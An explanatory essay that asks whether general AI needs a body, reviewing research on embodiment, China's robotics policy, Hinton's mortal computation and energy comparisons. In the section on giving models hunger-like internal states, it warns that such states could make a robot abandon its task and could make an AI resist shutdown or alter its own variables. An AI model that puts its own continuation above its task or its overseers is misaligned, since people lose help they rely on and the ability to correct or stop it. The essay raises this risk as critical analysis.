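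AGI has no agreed test, so whether a system has reached it depends on what experts find convincing. Tan and Jaiswal also predict that most careful researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI has successfully operated a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled situations. Even a child who can't pass a bar exam can handle surprises all day without being retrained.

This may be right as a prediction about experts. A long trial in real homes would be harder to prepare for than a written exam, and it would test many abilities together. But passing such a trial could be convincing evidence of intelligence without being a requirement for it. The physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move for decades, and nobody needed to see him perform physical tasks to recognise his intelligence.

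### A router with a body

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, also call embodiment the necessary next step towards AGI, but for a different reason. They think language models make things up because the models don't care about the truth. A wrong answer has no consequences for a chatbot, whereas an animal that misjudges a cliff edge may die. They therefore want agents that value their own survival and their ties to people, and that keep learning from the results of their actions.

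The three work for Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment. One of their examples of an embodied agent is an intelligent router, which senses network traffic, redirects it and learns from the results. Because social media recommendation systems learn almost entirely from users' reactions, the three also consider them closer to embodiment than language models are.

If a router counts as embodied, the word no longer means having a body in the ordinary sense. A software agent that browsed the web and learned from its mistakes would also qualify. Paolo and colleagues' disagreement with many people who say AGI needs no body is therefore mainly about the word. They also disagree with Brooks about where to start, since they expect training on internet data to give an agent a head start before it begins to act, much as inborn knowledge helps a newborn.

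Paolo and colleagues also hope that embodied agents will be easier to align with human values, because setting a goal is simpler than cleaning up a huge body of training data. Their own example of recommendation systems counts against this. Those systems have had a clear goal, to hold people's attention, but Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that they can encourage addictive behaviour and spread harmful content.

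### Every known example

Behind all these positions is a shorter argument, which Fellous and colleagues make when they call people and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may be crucial. It can be written with its missing step filled in:

1. Every system that people agree is generally intelligent has a body.
2. If all known examples of something share a feature, that thing requires the feature.
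3. Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

Every known general intelligence has a body, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires one. Every known general intelligence also consists of cells, breathes oxygen and descends from the same ancestor, and nobody concludes that AGI must share these traits. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, apply similar reasoning to humanity's highest achievements and list embodiment among the essential ingredients of symphonies and scientific theories. The same objection applies, because composers and scientists share many bodily traits that a machine might not need to do the same work.

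Birds were an existence proof that heavy objects can fly, but they didn't show that flight requires feathers. Even several independent examples can share a feature that isn't necessary. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, all of which flapped their wings, yet aeroplanes fly without flapping theirs. Engineers could tell which feature mattered only once they understood how wings produce lift.

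Intelligence also evolved in more than one branch of the animal kingdom, since octopuses and apes are very distant relatives. But their common ancestor already had a body, and natural selection can only work on organisms that have one. This makes the observation almost useless as a test. Let E be the fact that every known general intelligence has a body, and N the claim that a body is necessary. Then

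$$\frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not } N)} \approx \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

Whether or not a body is necessary, evolution would have produced only intelligences with bodies, so E shouldn't change anyone's confidence in N.

The argument is stronger as advice than as proof. If only one route to general intelligence is known to work, it is sensible to stay close to it when nobody knows which parts are essential. That supports building robots, but it doesn't show that other routes would fail. Showing that a body is necessary requires explaining what it provides that a machine couldn't get another way.

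### Four abilities without a body

Ma and Narayanan try to show that a body provides nothing indispensable. They take five well-known definitions of intelligence and argue that any system with four abilities would satisfy all of them. They then ask what each ability requires:

1. **Motivation** requires a system to rank some situations above others. Patterns among symbols don't provide a ranking, so it has to come from something outside the symbols, such as money earned or a person's approval.
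2. **Prediction** requires neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone.
3. **Understanding of cause and effect** requires a system to act and see what changes. The surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they can be digital.
4. **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs already do this in chess and Go.

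None of the four requires a body, and three of them require grounding. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

A theorist who thinks intelligence needs a body could say that motivation comes from the struggle to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment, so equally difficult goals in an equally rich digital world should produce intelligence too.

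Another objection is that digital worlds are too coarse to stand in for the real one. One reply is that samples can capture a continuous signal completely if they are taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear sounds up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a compact disc, with 44,100 samples a second, can record everything they hear. The reply is fair for sound, but for touch it holds only in principle, because nobody has a device that records everything a hand feels or a simulator that can reproduce it.

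Ma and Narayanan's argument has a gap, because building an ability may require a body even if the ability's definition doesn't mention one. They partly concede this for physical intuition. They think a system could learn it from recordings, but that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way". They add that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition, because intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, which could be entirely digital. That answer is less satisfying for someone who wants an AI to run a farm than for someone who wants it to write software.

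The July 2026 paper *What General Intelligence Requires* takes a middle position. Its author, Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, includes embodiment in a list of 23 constraints on general intelligence. He concedes that the evidence doesn't show a body to be essential, but argues that bodily experience provides ways of organising thought that training on language alone can't.

Bakshi observes that even robots controlled by vision-language-action models learn in the reverse order from children. A child handles cups before learning the word, while such a model learns "cup" and "gently" from the web before controlling a robot arm. He suspects that this order leaves something out. Researchers could test this hypothesis by training two otherwise identical models on the same data in opposite orders.

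The paper isn't fully consistent, though. Bakshi says he lists a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, and by that rule the moderate claim is too weak to justify listing embodiment. The claim also concerns only language, while the leading models now learn from images, video and their own actions too. People born blind or without arms still acquire most of the concepts that the missing sense or limb would seem to supply, which suggests a further limit to the claim.

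### Giving a model something like hunger

A body has to keep itself going as well as sense and act on its surroundings, and a group led by the University of Southern California wants to give AI models an equivalent of this self-maintenance. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external embodiment, which is dealing with the world, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's own state. The team published the argument in *Neuron* in April 2026. Antonio Damasio, who described the patient Elliot, is one of the authors, and another works at Google DeepMind.

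Kadambi and colleagues want a model to have internal variables, such as energy, temperature and arousal, that change over time and influence what it remembers, attends to and does next. These variables could be numbers in a program. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, the university's account of the paper, that the team doesn't think AI has to replicate human biology. The proposal therefore doesn't require a physical body, although the team also discusses robots with sensors in their joints.

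Kadambi and colleagues' evidence that current models lack something comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a person. People immediately see a human figure, but Gemini 2.0 described one display as a constellation. Later Gemini models recognised the figure, though turning the picture by 20 degrees still confused every model in the test. Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to fix such errors. The improvement so far didn't require internal states such as hunger or a heartbeat, so the test is weak evidence that these states in particular are what the models lack.

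The safety argument is more original. "Today's AI systems have no built-in costs or disincentives," Akila Kadambi, the lead author, told McNulty. An animal has to keep its body stable and judge risks, which restrains its behaviour. The team expects a model with similar restraints to be less reckless, and to ask for more information when it is unsure instead of guessing.

Developers can already discourage guessing with a scoring rule. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. An internal state would have to do something this rule doesn't. For example, it might last, so that a model would stay cautious for a while after making several mistakes.

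Kadambi and colleagues also hope that internal states will make AI kinder. They cite experiments in which simulated agents helped each other only if one agent's internal state depended on the other's. A toy version shows why. Suppose agent A wants to keep this quantity as small as possible:

$$D_A = (100 - h_A)^2 + c\,(100 - h_B)^2$$

Here h_A and h_B are the two agents' battery levels out of 100, and c is how much B's shortage matters to A. A is at 90, B is at 50, and A has a spare battery pack worth 10 points. If A uses the pack itself, the first term falls from 100 to 0. If A gives it to B, the second term falls from 2,500c to 1,600c, a drop of 900c. A therefore gives the pack away if c is more than one-ninth. If c is zero, A never gives it away, however low B's battery is.

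An agent can have needs without being kind, as a cat playing with a mouse shows. The kindness comes from c, which the designers have to choose. They would also have to decide whose needs count and keep the agent from changing the numbers.

The first term is risky because it gives the agent a reason to protect itself. One test that Kadambi and colleagues propose would check whether a model keeps its internal state stable by resting or looking for "food", even when this conflicts with its task. A robot that behaved this way might leave to recharge while it was holding a ladder for someone. Many safety researchers worry that capable AI systems will resist being switched off, and a built-in need to keep going could make that more likely. The proposal must address this risk before it can count as a safety measure.

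### China's bet on robots

Chinese scientists and officials have backed embodiment more publicly than their counterparts elsewhere. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects policy documents and statements by leading researchers. It contrasts China with the United States and Europe, where many AI scientists and large companies consider language models the most promising route to AGI.

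In May 2023, the city of Beijing named embodied intelligence as one of several new paths to general AI. An October 2024 guide from China's national standards library grades embodied systems in stages, and the final stage, G5, is AGI. In March 2025, the premier's annual work report mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time.

Some Chinese scientists consider embodied intelligence essential. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called it "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Others treat it as one option. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists three paths to AGI: models trained on big data, embodied models and emulation of the brain. Like Fellous and colleagues, Chinese researchers often count simulated bodies as embodiment.

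The commercial motives are at least as clear. A Beijing plan for 2025 to 2027 sets targets of about 10,000 embodied robots at work and a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a report for the Berlin institute MERICS, connect the policy to a growing shortage of workers, rising wages and the aim of keeping whole industrial supply chains inside China. They also mention economic power, military power and "possibly" AGI. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, write that Beijing believes real dominance in AI will come from machines that can act in the physical world.

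Investors have followed. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese companies in the field raised about 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, though it called the statistics incomplete.

Hannas and colleagues argue that China doesn't have to choose between useful robots and AGI, because it expects the same work to produce both. This makes China's policy weak evidence about whether embodiment leads to AGI, since a country short of factory workers has good reason to build robots even if they never become generally intelligent. Hannas and colleagues also warn that embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically and that the research may only produce better robots.

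One of several theoretical advantages of embodied AI is that networked robots can share what they learn in real time while each gathers different experience. People can't do this, even though they also have bodies.

### What Hinton thinks brains can't do

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks this kind of sharing gives digital systems a great advantage over brains. His paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) contrasts ordinary computing with what he calls mortal computation.

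A digital program is separate from the machine that runs it. Any suitable chip will give the same results from the same weights, so the weights can still be used after every chip that ran them has failed. A brain's knowledge consists largely of the strengths of the connections between its nerve cells. Copying those strengths into another brain would be useless because its cells and connections are different. When a person dies, their knowledge is lost unless they have passed it on.

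Identical copies can also learn together. Suppose K copies of a network each practise on different data and work out how they would change a certain weight. They then all make the average change:

$$\Delta w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta w_k$$

If training on one copy's experience would raise a weight by 0.02 and training on another's would lower it by 0.01, both copies apply the average and raise it by 0.005. The copies stay identical, and each learns from the other's experience. A thousand copies practising for a day can collect almost three years of experience this way.

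People have to share knowledge through words and demonstrations. Hinton has estimated in talks that a sentence conveys perhaps a hundred bits. Copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights exchange 16 trillion bits when they share those weights. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, since most of those bits convey very little, while a sentence like "The bridge is down" can save a driver's life. But copying weights can pass on a skill like riding a bicycle, which no sentence can teach a person.

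Hinton contrasts digital with biological hardware, so his argument is not one against bodies. Robots with digital controllers can also pool what they learn. In 2016 Google researchers had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects for about two months, and used all the experience from more than 800,000 attempts to train one network.

However, bodies make sharing skills less exact. Unlike copies of a program, two robot arms differ slightly in friction, camera position and wear. If a robot's shoulder sensor is off by one degree, the hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm will be more than a centimetre from its calculated position. A skill copied from another robot may then need adjustment.

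### Wear, waiting and price

Paolo and colleagues count this kind of drift among the main challenges for embodied AI, because sensors and motors are imprecise when they leave the factory and get worse with age. A controller therefore has to keep adapting to its own body as well as its surroundings. Software doesn't wear out. The chips that run it do fail, but a data centre can move the program to another machine without the program having to learn to use the new hardware.

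Better hardware also can't speed up physical events. A cup that falls from a table 80 centimetres high takes 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, and dough takes hours to rise. Simulators can run such events faster, which is why Paolo and colleagues expect them to be as important for embodied AI as datasets have been for language models. Robots can't safely make up the time by moving faster, because an arm that moves twice as fast hits a bystander with four times the energy.

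Robots are also more expensive to multiply than software. Copying a program costs nothing, and the copy needs only computing time to run, but each additional robot has to be built in a factory. A fleet of 100,000 robots, the number that could close Goldberg's data gap in three years, would cost $3 billion at Binder's price of $30,000 each, before repairs and operators. An industry can afford that, since Chinese companies in the field raised about as much in one quarter, but a software company with enough chips can start 100,000 copies of an agent in an afternoon.

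These are handicaps for a machine that learns mostly through its own physical practice, but they matter much less for one that learns most things from data or simulation and uses a body to learn the rest.

### Twenty watts

People often cite the brain's low energy use as evidence that brains work in some way that engineers have missed. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, lists a maximum of 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Large models need several such chips at once.

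The difference is even larger for learning. A brain that uses 20 watts for 18 years consumes about 3.2 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 6,800 brains from birth to age 18. The comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain's abilities before birth and the energy used to cool Meta's computers.

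The training energy per user falls as more people use a model. Divided among a million users, the energy used to train Llama comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each, enough to run a brain for 45 days. Answering a question takes far less. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, which is less time than many people would need to write the answer.

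The brain's energy efficiency doesn't come from having a body. Fellous and colleagues attribute part of language models' high power use to the fact that digital computers only simulate a neural network, whereas a brain computes directly with the physics of its cells. They suggest chips that work more like the brain, using continuously varying voltages. Hinton points out a drawback of taking this approach to its limit. If training adapts the weights to one chip's physical quirks, they may be useless on any other chip. The system is then mortal, because what it has learned is lost when its chip fails. So engineers may have to choose between the brain's energy efficiency and a digital computer's ability to copy learned weights, whether or not the system has a body.

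A robot's body adds to its energy use. NVIDIA lists its Jetson Thor computer for robots at 40 to 130 watts. The company Figure said in 2025 that its humanoid's 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts five hours. That is an average of 460 watts for the whole machine, between four and five times what a resting person uses.

The table compares a person, a robot with a digital controller and a system that exists only as software.

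| | Person | Robot | Software system | Does embodiment explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts for the brain, 100 for the whole body | Up to 130 watts for an on-board computer, several hundred in all | Up to 700 watts for each H100 chip, and usually several chips | Mostly no. The type of hardware does, apart from the power for a robot's motors |
| Copying | Impossible; people teach each other | Exact for the controller, but someone has to build each body | Exact, and quick if chips are available | Partly. Digital hardware allows copying, and bodies make it expensive |
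| Speed | Real time | Real time, and usually slower than a person | Much faster than real time in a digital world, but has to wait for people and experiments | Mostly yes, for anything physical |
| Learning from its own actions | Continuous, from birth | Possible, but most robots learn only when developers train them | Possible, but the weights usually stay fixed during use | No. The training method does |
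| Touch | Thousands of sensors in each hand | Often only a few force sensors | None | Yes for software. For robots, the quality of the sensors does |
| Repair | Heals many injuries by itself | People replace the parts, and the controller survives | People replace the chips, and the program moves elsewhere | Partly. Bodies wear out, but healing depends on living tissue |

A machine can learn from its own actions without a body, although this is the ability that critics of disembodied AI most often trace to having one. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, while most robots don't learn from their actions once they are in use. A developer who wants a machine to keep learning has to update it without damaging what it already knows, and giving it a body doesn't solve that problem.
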